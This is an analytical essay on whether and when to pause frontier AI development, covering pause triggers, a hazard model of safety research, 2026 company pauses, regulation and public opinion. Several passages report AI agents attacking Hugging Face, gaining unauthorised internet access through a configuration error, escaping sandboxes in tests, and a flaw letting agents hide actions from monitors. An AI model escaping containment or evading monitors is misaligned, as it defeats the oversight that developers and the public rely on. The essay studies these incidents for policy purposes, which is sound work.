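A trigger has to leave enough time for people to respond. The length of tasks that models can complete in METR's tests has doubled about every four months. If governments need a year to stop development after a warning, that length will double three times at that rate before they finish, so the trigger has to be set at one-eighth of the length considered dangerous. If the response is a treaty that takes two years, the trigger has to be set at one sixty-fourth of that length. With an off-switch that works within a month, it could be set at about 84 percent. The trigger could be set later if progress on real research is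 slower than on METR's tasks, and would have to be set earlier if AI accelerates its own development. In either case, governments that build the off-switch in advance can set the trigger later and still stop in time.

Amodei makes a similar point about legislation. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and in that time AI may go from an amusing toy to what he calls a "country of geniuses". A test before public release could also come too late, because METR found that unreleased models were speeding up research at Anthropic. Amodei's November principles address this by covering training and internal use.

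The proposed waits alone buy little time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, applied them to the AI Futures Project's latest model of how quickly AI could improve itself. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. These results depend on the forecasting model's assumptions, but both delays are much shorter than the year or two Amodei hoped for in September. The waits look more useful as a chance to inspect each model, provided the regulator uses its power to extend them when an inspection finds a problem.

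Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project would pause first and make restarting, rather than stopping, depend on a trigger. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to convince China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind.

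Häggström objects to moderation itself. In September he compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50 km/h when the driver should stop. After reading the November essay, he raised the 50 km/h to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). The comparison is persuasive if the driver can't see the edge at all. Supporters of a trigger believe that tests give some warning, so their position depends on whether the warning comes early enough to stop.

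### Obeying it

Anthropic once made a commitment of this kind, promising to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a case for the change, since a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But the pause now depends on how close the race is as well as on the danger, and companies are most tempted to ignore a warning when the race is close.

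The exception may also cover most situations. Bostrom says it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use for a late pause. If that is right, even a sincere company would have almost no time for the months of intensive safety work that make a late pause attractive in Bostrom's model.

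Companies have sometimes accepted delays without waiting for rivals. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at what it calls "a real competitive cost". Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said no incident had prompted the decision. These actions show that some restraint is possible, but neither company gave up more than a few weeks or months of work, and each decided for itself when it had done enough.

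Outsiders can't easily check such promises. The blog Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. Its author believes a delay occurred, because Anthropic had already disclosed one in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The 14-day rule is harder to verify because it exempts research on safety, security and alignment, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify. An embedded evaluator could check those decisions, but would need the right to report violations, and someone else would need the power to act on the reports.

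The companies proposing limits also stand to gain from them. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq 11 days before Amodei's November essay, raising $81.3 billion according to UA.News. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that his proposals would bring accusations of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. A large company can afford audits that might burden a small one, and OpenAI says it wants shared standards so that cautious companies don't lose ground. These motives are a reason for outsiders to write the rules and choose the thresholds, but they don't show that the rules are wrong. Someone worried only about safety would also want a pause that binds every competitor, for the reasons *Pacing the Frontier* gives.

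A plan to stop late can give companies a reason to go faster now. The more lead a company has, the longer it can pause at the end, so each can justify racing as preparation for caution. Amodei acknowledges part of this problem. He thinks Anthropic can best persuade others to adopt good safety practices if it is the leading company, but that being ahead also speeds up the field. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this trade-off is a bad one if the practices companies then copy are still inadequate. Bostrom's advice to hurry through Phase 1 has the same weakness when several companies follow it, because they may all reach dangerous systems sooner, with no lead that would let any of them pause.

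For that situation, Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could agree to temporarily suspend large training runs, with inspectors confirming that their biggest AI data centres were idle. Neither side would need a lead, but both would have to agree on inspection arrangements before the danger appeared.

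## Whether extra time makes advanced AI safer

People who want to pause now and those who want to pause later both expect researchers to use the extra months to make AI safer. The value of a pause depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, and nobody has measured that.

### When slowing down adds danger

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan works out what follows if safety research is productive, weak or useless. In his model, safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces both state hazard, the danger of time spent with a model, and step hazard, the danger of advancing to a stronger one:

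Monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of advance) × e^(−S)

Each increase of about 0.69 in S halves the danger. In the main version of the model, knowledge never loses its value, so early research makes every later AI model safer.

If safety research achieved nothing, a slowdown would raise the total danger by adding state hazard. Gan calculates that, under this assumption, the AI Futures Project's minimum compute shares for customers and safety would add 5.4 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. A rule that limited AI research to older models would add 16.8 points, because most of the delay it causes comes near the end, when the models in use are most dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, whom Gan cites, show that faster technological development can lower total risk when standing still isn't safe.

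A one-year pause at the beginning would lower the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learned anything, because compute would keep growing during the pause and the company would then get through the dangerous later stages faster. This assumes that taking a step quickly doesn't make it more dangerous, and Gan accepts that the pause could add risk if that is wrong.

### Seventeen months at best

Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this takes 18 months. The company uses half its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. Its total compute doubles every six months.

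A regulator promises to limit the combined hazard from three frontier companies to 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent each. It also promises not to delay any level of capability by more than 12 months, because a longer delay might let a rival take the lead. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how quickly safety research works.

1. With no safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which means a catastrophe would be about 94 percent likely within a month.
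2. That is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to reduce the danger by a factor of 57.
3. A reduction of that size takes about 5.8 halvings.
4. If the company spent all its compute on safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the whole reduction would take about 17 months.

The regulator has 30 months, made up of the 18 that development would take at full speed and the 12 more that the deadline allows. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises. The true minimum is higher, because the 57 percent figure leaves no compute for building the model that the research is meant to make safe.

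Moving all compute into safety research gives it 20 times its usual share but makes it only 2.74 times as fast. This follows from Gan's assumptions that half of ordinary safety progress needs no dedicated compute (a company can learn by studying the models it already runs, for example) and that the other half has diminishing returns to compute.

### Learn, then replay

Gan proposes that the company first spend all its compute on safety research for up to a year, while capability stands still. It would then follow the development path it would have followed at full speed, starting a year late. Because its compute has quadrupled by then, research that would have needed half of its chips needs only an eighth. In the safest version, the other seven-eighths go to safety research until development finishes in month 30.

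This version keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. At 69 percent, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent for a company that goes at full speed with safety research as productive as Gan assumes. The full-speed company's risk would be even higher if its research were less productive.

The following table compares the plans when research is as productive as Gan assumes.

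| Plan | Learning stage | Risk of catastrophe | Keeps the ceiling? | Services customers lose over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | None | 75% | No | None |
| All spare compute goes to safety research | 12 months | 2% | Yes | 13% |
| Safety research gets its usual 5 percent after the learning stage | 12 months | 9% | No | 4.7% |
| Cheapest plan of this kind that keeps the ceiling | 7.5 months | 8% | Yes | 4.1% |

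The five-year losses look small because they include the years after development ends, when customers get full service from a much better model. Over the first two years, customers lose everything under the safest plan and about half under the other two.

Any company would find this hard, because the safest plan gives customers nothing for two and a half years, and even the least disruptive one cuts them off for seven and a half months. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months whatever the company does, but companies buy chips with money from customers and from investors who expect the company to have customers. If a company without revenue acquired chips more slowly, replaying the development path would take a larger share of its compute and leave less for safety.

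### Judgments, not measurements

None of these figures comes from observation. Gan takes five judgments from the AI Futures Project: the 18 months, the 75 percent risk at full speed, the three companies, the year before a rival catches up, and a guess that the risk would fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's danger and a government capped it. He treats the assessments and cap as a one-year pause at the start. He then calculates that, for the pause to reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent, each month of safety research at the usual 5 percent share would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later danger.

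Gan therefore assumes that a year's pause helps a great deal, so his results can't be evidence that it does. They are more useful for working out what a regulator could promise if the assumption were true, and how much would go wrong if it were not. A company that slowed down whenever it reached the ceiling would finish 25 months late at half the assumed productivity, and 52 months late at a quarter.

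Other estimates of the starting risk are much lower. Gan cites Samotsvety Forecasting's 25 percent estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. A lower starting risk doesn't change the minimum productivity in his model, because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. But a critic who thinks the danger is small can still reject the exercise, since a regulator would have less reason to demand such a low ceiling.

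Gan also tested the rules on ten versions of how safety research might work. A pause that moved compute from capability research to safety research early lowered the risk in every version, by between 21 and 68 points. The risk ceiling's effect ranged from raising the risk by 24 points to lowering it by 74. The ceiling does badly when it delays a company late, with dangerous models already in use and research too weak to make them safer.

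### Safety research without a pause

A company can do more safety research without delaying any model if it takes the compute from customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan compares this with taking the compute from capability research. Under the same assumptions, cutting customers' services by 11.5 percent over the 18 months, with most of the cut early, would free enough compute for research to lower the risk from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the risk started lower. The best rule he tested that also slowed capability research lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point for the same loss of services.

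A pause therefore has to be compared with this alternative, which involves no delay. Gan's figures still strongly support a pause if a 51 percent risk is unacceptable, because a year of research at the start reduces that risk much further. But they count against a pause in which companies do no extra safety work.

Whether taking compute from customers or from capability research would harm customers less depends partly on whether the research chips could serve them as soon as development ended. If so, delaying development would harm customers more than taking some of their compute early. Otherwise, slowing capability research would do less harm. The answer also changes when a company already spends most of its compute on research. Gan puts the turning point at 64 percent and reports that, according to one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to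 something other than serving paying customers. For that company, taking compute from capability research would do less harm.

Earlier proposals set a share for safety without specifying who should pay. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote, over four years, 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence. The following year Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Inspectors would again struggle to tell safety research from capability research.

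### Early months or late ones

Gan works out the value of a short pause with a simple formula. It assumes that the company continues exactly as before once the pause ends:

Value of an extra month = knowledge gained × danger still ahead − danger of standing still

At the start of the 18 months, nearly all the danger lies ahead and pausing is fairly safe, so the first month of a pause lowers the risk the most. The size of the reduction depends on what the company does with its chips. If safety research keeps its usual share, a one-month pause lowers the risk from 75 percent to about 72 percent. If the company moves its capability-research compute to safety, the risk falls to about 68 or 69 percent. If all the chips serve customers, as in the AI Futures Project's emergency measure, the risk falls by only about one and a half percentage points.

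Later pauses are worth less. By month 16, a pause does more harm than good, even with the usual safety research, because the company would already have a very dangerous model during the pause and little development would remain for the pause to make safer. At full speed, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months.

In Bostrom's multiphase model, the later months can be the valuable ones, because research speeds up once the dangerous system exists. Gan tested this by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months and that half of the early knowledge becomes useless for the strongest models. In the test, the company pauses for 12 months and moves its capability-research compute to safety.

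| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start the pause | Fall in risk, from 75 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points |
| Three times higher | All | 0 | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points |
| Three times higher | Half | 9.2 | 47.9 points |

Rising productivity in safety research doesn't by itself change the best time for a year-long pause. A year of research at the start removes about nine-tenths of the later danger, so more productive research has little left to remove. But for a short pause, applying Gan's formula to month 12 gives an extra month about three-quarters of the value it has at the start. Safety research would have to be only about a quarter more productive by then for the later month to be just as good. So someone who expects a pause of only a few weeks has more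 reason to save it for later than someone who expects a year.

Waiting for the best moment to pause also gains less than it might seem. In the last row of the table, an immediate pause would cut the risk by 44.8 points, only 3.1 fewer than a pause at month 9.2. Missing that moment could shrink the reduction by far more.

A regulator who has promised a ceiling has an even narrower window for a pause, because a late pause can't undo danger that people have already faced. With the assumptions in the last row and a ceiling about three times looser than the one in Gan's scenario, the regulator can keep the promise with a 12-month pause only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier start fails because too much of the knowledge becomes useless before the end, and a later one fails because the company has already exceeded the ceiling. A government would have about ten weeks to act, and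 it would need to know fairly precisely how far development had gone.

Gan and Bostrom also disagree about the risk during a pause. In Bostrom's simplest model, the catastrophe can happen only at launch, so a finished system is safe to study until someone launches it. Gan counts the danger from that system in every month of the pause. Even if stronger models make research more productive, stopping late is a good plan only if companies can hold such a model securely. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, which is a reason to doubt that companies can do this.

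### Do stronger models make safety research easier?

Amodei believes that stronger models make safety research more productive, and calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". Belrose's fear that a pause would confine researchers to weak models rests on the same premise. If they are right, a halt today would do more for safety than a halt at GPT-4, which would have done very little.

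Neither of them offers a measurement. Both can point to behaviour that researchers could not have studied in weaker models, but that shows only that there is more to learn. It doesn't show that a month of work now removes a larger share of the remaining danger than before, which is what productivity means in Gan's model. Stronger models may also create new problems as fast as they reveal old ones.

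The best evidence on Amodei's side comes from computer security. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, some of which let them move between systems and reach the internet. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which Amodei considers typical of AI-driven searches for flaws across the industry. Claude, Anthropic's model, is also helping to write replacements for software the company used to get from outside.

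Weaker models could not have done this as well, which gives some support to the argument that later months are more productive. But an attack on a computer system either works or fails, so progress is easy to check. Nobody has an equally clear test of whether a model will pursue the goals its developers intended, particularly if the model can recognise a test. A company could therefore become much better at containing its models while learning little about how to align them. Better containment would reduce state hazard during a pause, but it might fail against a model that can find flaws its predecessors missed.

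However, OpenAI says its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. If that continues, researchers will have stronger models to study but will be less able to tell what those models are doing.

### What the companies did when they stopped

Three interruptions in 2026 show what companies do with extra time when they take it.

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, from November |
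|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Two weeks, and longer for the largest training run | 11 days | At least six weeks |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Pretraining of the next model |
| Main work | Isolating training systems, monitoring, alignment training | Testing whether agents could escape, and repairing flaws | Protecting model weights, improving alignment |
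| Published results | A description of the stricter controls | Flaws found and repaired | Staff moved and security issues fixed |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI says it used the two weeks to strengthen isolation and network controls, monitor more activity, and improve its alignment training. It then resumed smaller runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold while the company used the smaller ones to study how models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

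Within about three weeks, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped again and didn't resume until 1 October. The incident doesn't prove that the August work was useless, since it might have been worse without that work. But the company had just spent two weeks improving its network controls, and its agents could still find flaws once they were told to look.

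During the second pause OpenAI repaired those flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It says its agents found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to exploit. In October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research published a separate review, carried out earlier in the year, that describes a flaw that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it uses in practice, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

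Anthropic's delay lasts longer but covers only the pretraining of its next model, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. Mathur reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and customer-serving teams to alignment, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The company has set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal. It is also improving its training data and reinforcement learning tasks, and it is checking new methods before using them to see whether they make models harder to monitor.

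Staff transfers are the part of Anthropic's pause that most resembles a pause in Gan's model, where the gain comes from moving people and chips to safety research. Outsiders can't tell how much capability research stopped. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a generation of models and would have spent these weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if the delay were a cover for racing ahead. A third thought it was more than a delay, because Anthropic was moving researchers from capability work to safety. All three could be right, since Anthropic might have chosen a convenient moment for a real change.

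The model gives a rough idea of how much such short delays could achieve. If Anthropic had moved all its capability-research compute to safety for six weeks, and if safety research were as productive as Gan assumes, it would have removed about 23 percent of all later danger. OpenAI's 11 days would have removed about 6 or 7 percent, and a full year would remove about 89 percent. These figures are generous to the companies because neither reported moving all that compute, and much of the work went into security, which may help less with stronger models than the safety knowledge in Gan's model does.

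Neither company has published an estimate of how much the danger fell. They report flaws, repairs and transferred staff, which show that people did useful work but not whether the next model will be safer to train. A better test would compare the same model before and after the changes, for example by measuring how often its agents try to leave their environment and how often monitors catch them. It could also check whether the improvement lasts when a stronger model replaces it. That check matters most for a pause, because Gan's early months are so valuable only if what researchers learn from current models still works on later ones.

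According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It could make that decision much more informative by publishing the standard it expects the next model to meet, and the results of its tests against that standard, before it resumes training.

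## Whether extra time produces deliberation and government capacity

According to the fourth premise of the option-value claim, voters and legislatures, like safety researchers, could use the months that a pause provides. They need time to decide what they want from advanced AI and then to acquire the means to enforce it. A public can decide what it wants but have no way to act on the decision, or a government can hire inspectors without asking anyone what they should protect.

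### The 2023 list

The people who signed the Future of Life Institute's letter in March 2023 wanted developers and policymakers to build at least seven things. The table compares five of them with the main laws and agencies in place by December 2026.

| Demand | European Union | United States and its states | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators dedicated to AI | The AI Office, which gained powers to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026 | No federal regulator; a federal testing centre works with companies by agreement; New York's oversight office starts in 2027 | The AI Security Institute tests models but has no legal powers | An existing agency, the Cyberspace Administration, regulates AI services |
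| Tracking of strong models and large pools of compute | Developers report models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | No federal duty; California makes large developers publish safety plans for models above 10²⁶ operations | No duty | Providers register public-facing services |
| Marking of AI-made content | Labelling duties in the AI Act | A California law for large providers | No general duty | Compulsory visible and hidden labels since September 2025 |
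| Auditing and certification | Checks on high-risk systems, now due in 2027 and 2028 | Voluntary outside evaluation | Voluntary testing by the Institute | Security assessments before public release |
| Liability for harm | Product-liability rules that cover software from December 2026 | Ordinary law, plus penalties in some states | Ordinary law | Ordinary law |

The other two demands were public money for safety research and well-resourced institutions to help society cope with economic and political disruption. Britain made the clearest start on funding research, with an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. None of the four governments has built institutions to handle disruption on the scale the signatories wanted, although *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about eight in ten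 Americans want the federal government to make protecting workers a high priority.

The European Union has the fullest set of rules. The United States has weakened its tracking of AI development. President Biden's October 2023 order, which Aguirre welcomed a year after the letter, required developers to report their largest training runs to the government, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Aguirre also complained in 2024 that companies faced little or no legal liability when people used their systems to do harm. Liability remains one of the weakest items on the list, and the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI liability law in 2025.

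### Forty-five months without a pause

Governments have had more than seven times the six months the letter asked for, and much of the list is still missing. A critic can conclude that another six months would achieve little, while a supporter can answer that legislators spent those years regulating something that kept changing. The EU's AI Act took 40 months from the Commission's first draft in April 2021 to its entry into force. The draft had almost nothing on general-purpose models, and legislators wrote most of the rules for them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. At the recent rate in METR's tests, the length of task that models can complete would grow about a thousandfold in 40 months.

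Neither conclusion follows from the record, because frontier development never paused during that period. The record does show that governments can build some capacity without a pause, and that time alone doesn't produce the rest. The advances a pause would stop may also be what holds legislators' attention, which would be a problem for supporters of a pause.

### What moved governments

Governments responded visibly to new AI capabilities in 2023. China published binding rules on generative AI about eight months after ChatGPT's release. Six months after its open letter calling for a pause, the Future of Life Institute recorded that the EU had strengthened its draft law, Congress had held hearings on large-scale risks and the White House had called emergency meetings. GPT-4 came out eight days before the letter, so the letter's own contribution is unclear.

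Incidents have influenced companies and public opinion more than American federal law. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and other alarms that summer, Trump and about twenty technology executives agreed on outside evaluations and regular meetings. The measures are voluntary and create no binding federal rules, according to Sada El-Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. A worse accident might do more. Aguirre points out that the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island effectively shut down the American nuclear industry, and expects a similar disaster to do the same to AI. Such a halt would happen without deliberation about its terms.

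Time alone has shifted public opinion slowly. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who think the government isn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 percent in April 2025 to 74 percent in March 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a rise from 65 to 68 percent between early 2026 and the summer, about the size of a typical margin of error.

California made good use of a delay in regulating AI. In September 2024 the governor vetoed a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm and required outside audits. The governor then asked a group of experts for advice. They reported the following June, and in September 2025 he signed a second Wiener bill, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. The extra year of debate,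 during which AI development continued, produced a law that could pass, though it requires less of companies than the vetoed bill.

The European Union did worse with its extra time. The AI Act gave companies and regulators two years to prepare for its duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions, and three years for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In July 2026, days before the first deadline, an amendment moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. The two years were meant for writing those standards, though the Commission had a point that a duty protects nobody if companies don't know how to meet it. The amendment left the duties on general-purpose models in place and added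 bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, harms that people can already see. Legislators who wanted a pause to last until safety standards were ready would face the same delays, except that late standards would then prolong the pause.

### The 2026 midterms

In November 2026 American voters gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). From January the party can open investigations, bargain over spending and block the president's nominees. It can't easily pass an AI law, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and then the president's signature. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* observes that a determined opponent can stop or dilute legislation far more easily than supporters can pass it.

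Accounts of the 2026 midterms disagree about how much AI affected the vote. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits opposition to data centres with shaping key races. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, report that some Democrats already see a mandate to act against AI companies. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* is more sceptical. It says AI came closest to being on the ballot in local measures on data centres. Of the successful measures, 21 were in Ohio, and they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. A month before the vote, few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI.

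Campaign spending is a poor measure of what voters wanted. NDTV Profit reports that 10 of the 17 congressional candidates backed by Public First won their races, as did 41 of the 48 backed by its rival, Leading the Future. Public First favours stricter AI rules and has Amodei among its funders. Leading the Future spent much of its money on safe seats. Both groups promote AI, so neither result measures support for a pause.

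Few prominent politicians have offered voters that choice. In August, Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that likely presidential candidates were avoiding the question. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was leading a House bill to halt data centres, but her chief of staff wouldn't comment on halting the technology itself. The election gave power to people who want to investigate AI companies but mostly haven't said whether they would stop them.

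### Between 21 and 68 percent

American polls find support for a halt anywhere from 21 to 68 percent, and much of the difference depends on the alternative.

Support for a pause is high when polls ask yes-or-no questions. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a summer 2025 survey of 1,509 adults, in which 67 percent favoured and 16 percent opposed a temporary halt to work on AI that could do most tasks better than people, to last until governments had stronger rules in place. Respondents were first told that some experts had proposed the pause. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, surveyed 2,000 adults that autumn and found that 64 percent wanted an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe. In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress described a bill that would pause advanced AI and ban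 superintelligence to more than 1,300 likely voters, and 68 percent backed it (Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026)).

Support for a pause falls when people can choose a middle option. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four answers about what American companies should do. Thirty percent of respondents wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. According to Sada El-Balad, 14 percent chose the current pace and 5 percent a faster one. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) has the cleanest comparison, because it made 1,007 likely voters choose between pairs of policies. A temporary ban on systems stronger than today's, until research proved them safe, beat no regulation by 63 percent to 17 but lost to mandatory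 safety standards by 66 to 21.

The same person may also accept several of these policies at once. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least 37 percent must have supported both that and an immediate pause. They were probably expressing the same worry in both answers. A government would have to ask different questions to learn which policy they would choose and how much they would give up for it.

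Some poll questions do mention a tradeoff. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans think the United States needs AI to compete and must develop it faster than China, and that very few want to stop it altogether. Polls also conflict on which age groups are more worried. The AI Policy Institute found that concern rose from 41 percent of voters under 35 to 73 percent of those over 64, while the Los Angeles Times reports more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60.

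The Program for Public Consultation (2025) tries to get more considered answers by first giving people background, for example that some AI programs have broken regulations without being told to. The pollster's choice of facts can also sway the answers. In the program's later survey (2026), 77 percent of Americans wanted their government to work on an international treaty regulating large-scale AI programs, with similar support among Republicans (78 percent) and Democrats (82 percent).

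### What happens when people deliberate

In a deliberative exercise, unlike in a poll, participants learn about a question and argue about it before they answer. Several organisations have held such exercises on AI.

In October 2023 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum commissioned by Meta, with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants answered the same questions before and after discussing AI chatbots in small online groups, and became somewhat more positive about AI's effects. Meta was free to do what it liked with the results.

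In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, but they didn't discuss the statements face to face, so the exercise provides little evidence about how views change. Anthropic turned the popular statements into a set of training principles, which overlapped by about half with the set its staff had written. A test model trained on the public's principles was about as capable as one trained on the company's and showed less social bias. Anthropic never sold the test model, but the following year it used one of the public's principles, about respect for disability rights, to train Claude 3.

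Taiwan's digital ministry gave participants a more direct route to a decision. In March 2024 it texted 200,000 random phone numbers, and 447 people spent a day online discussing AI-made scams and other false content. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify who is paying for advertisements, a measure participants had supported. Scam advertisements were already a political issue, so the law might have passed anyway.

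Belgium chose 60 residents by lot, and they met over three weekends in early 2024 to consider the future of AI in Europe. EU negotiators had already settled the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023.

None of these groups had to decide whether frontier development should continue, so they offer no evidence of what an informed public would say about a pause. They count against the simplest version of the fourth premise, because their deliberations took only days or weekends and happened while development continued. National opinion takes longer to form than the views of a few hundred people. But an earlier date, before the negotiators finished, would have helped the Belgian panel much more than extra weekends, and Meta's participants would have had no more power over Meta after a year of discussion.

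### When to deliberate

The British scholar David Collingridge described a problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time they can see those effects, businesses, laws and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He recalled that an early royal commission on the motor car had thought the car's worst problem was dust from untarred roads.

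The AI Act's first draft is a recent example of the risk of regulating too early. If the EU had deliberated in 2021 and then made the result permanent, it would have regulated the wrong thing despite the deliberation. The problem with regulating too late is also emerging. In the midterms, Public First and Leading the Future spent at least $117 million between them to influence who would write AI policy. Five years earlier, the industry's opponents would not have had to match such spending.

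A pause could help with half of Collingridge's dilemma. It slows the growth of the businesses and habits that make change expensive, but it doesn't reveal effects that appear only when people use stronger systems. In Fisher and Hanemann's terms, learning about those effects is dependent on development, so a legislature that paused early and waited to see them would wait indefinitely. Supporters who fear a catastrophe answer Collingridge differently. Rebuilding cities around fewer cars is expensive but possible, and they think AI may never reach a stage like that, because society can't correct a system that has already taken control.

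Collingridge put little faith in better forecasting. He advised people to prefer decisions they could easily correct once they knew more, much as the option-value economists do. For AI, this suggests settling some questions now and others later. People don't need to know how a future model will behave to decide how much risk of catastrophe they will accept, who may authorise a dangerous project, or what consent other countries are owed. The AI Policy Institute found that 82 percent of voters already agree that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. What evidence would be enough is a technical question, and the answer will change as researchers study stronger models. A threshold written into a treaty today would probably become outdated, as the 2021 draft did.

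This division is imperfect because people who have seen AI cure a disease, or have lost their job to it, may change how much risk they will accept. Even the early answers therefore need a review date.

### Who holds the option

A pause preserves options only for those with the power to use them. If companies decide when to stop and when to resume, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, a pause keeps choices open for the companies. Voters gain only if they can make binding decisions of their own.

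In the worked example, a pause that revealed for certain whether the system was safe was worthwhile if the chance of someone acting on a warning was more than one in eight. That is a low threshold for voters who want to cancel a dangerous project. But a pause long enough for a legislature to debate, pass and staff a law would cost more than a short one. If it cost 20 instead of 5, it would be worthwhile only if voters prevailed more than half the time.

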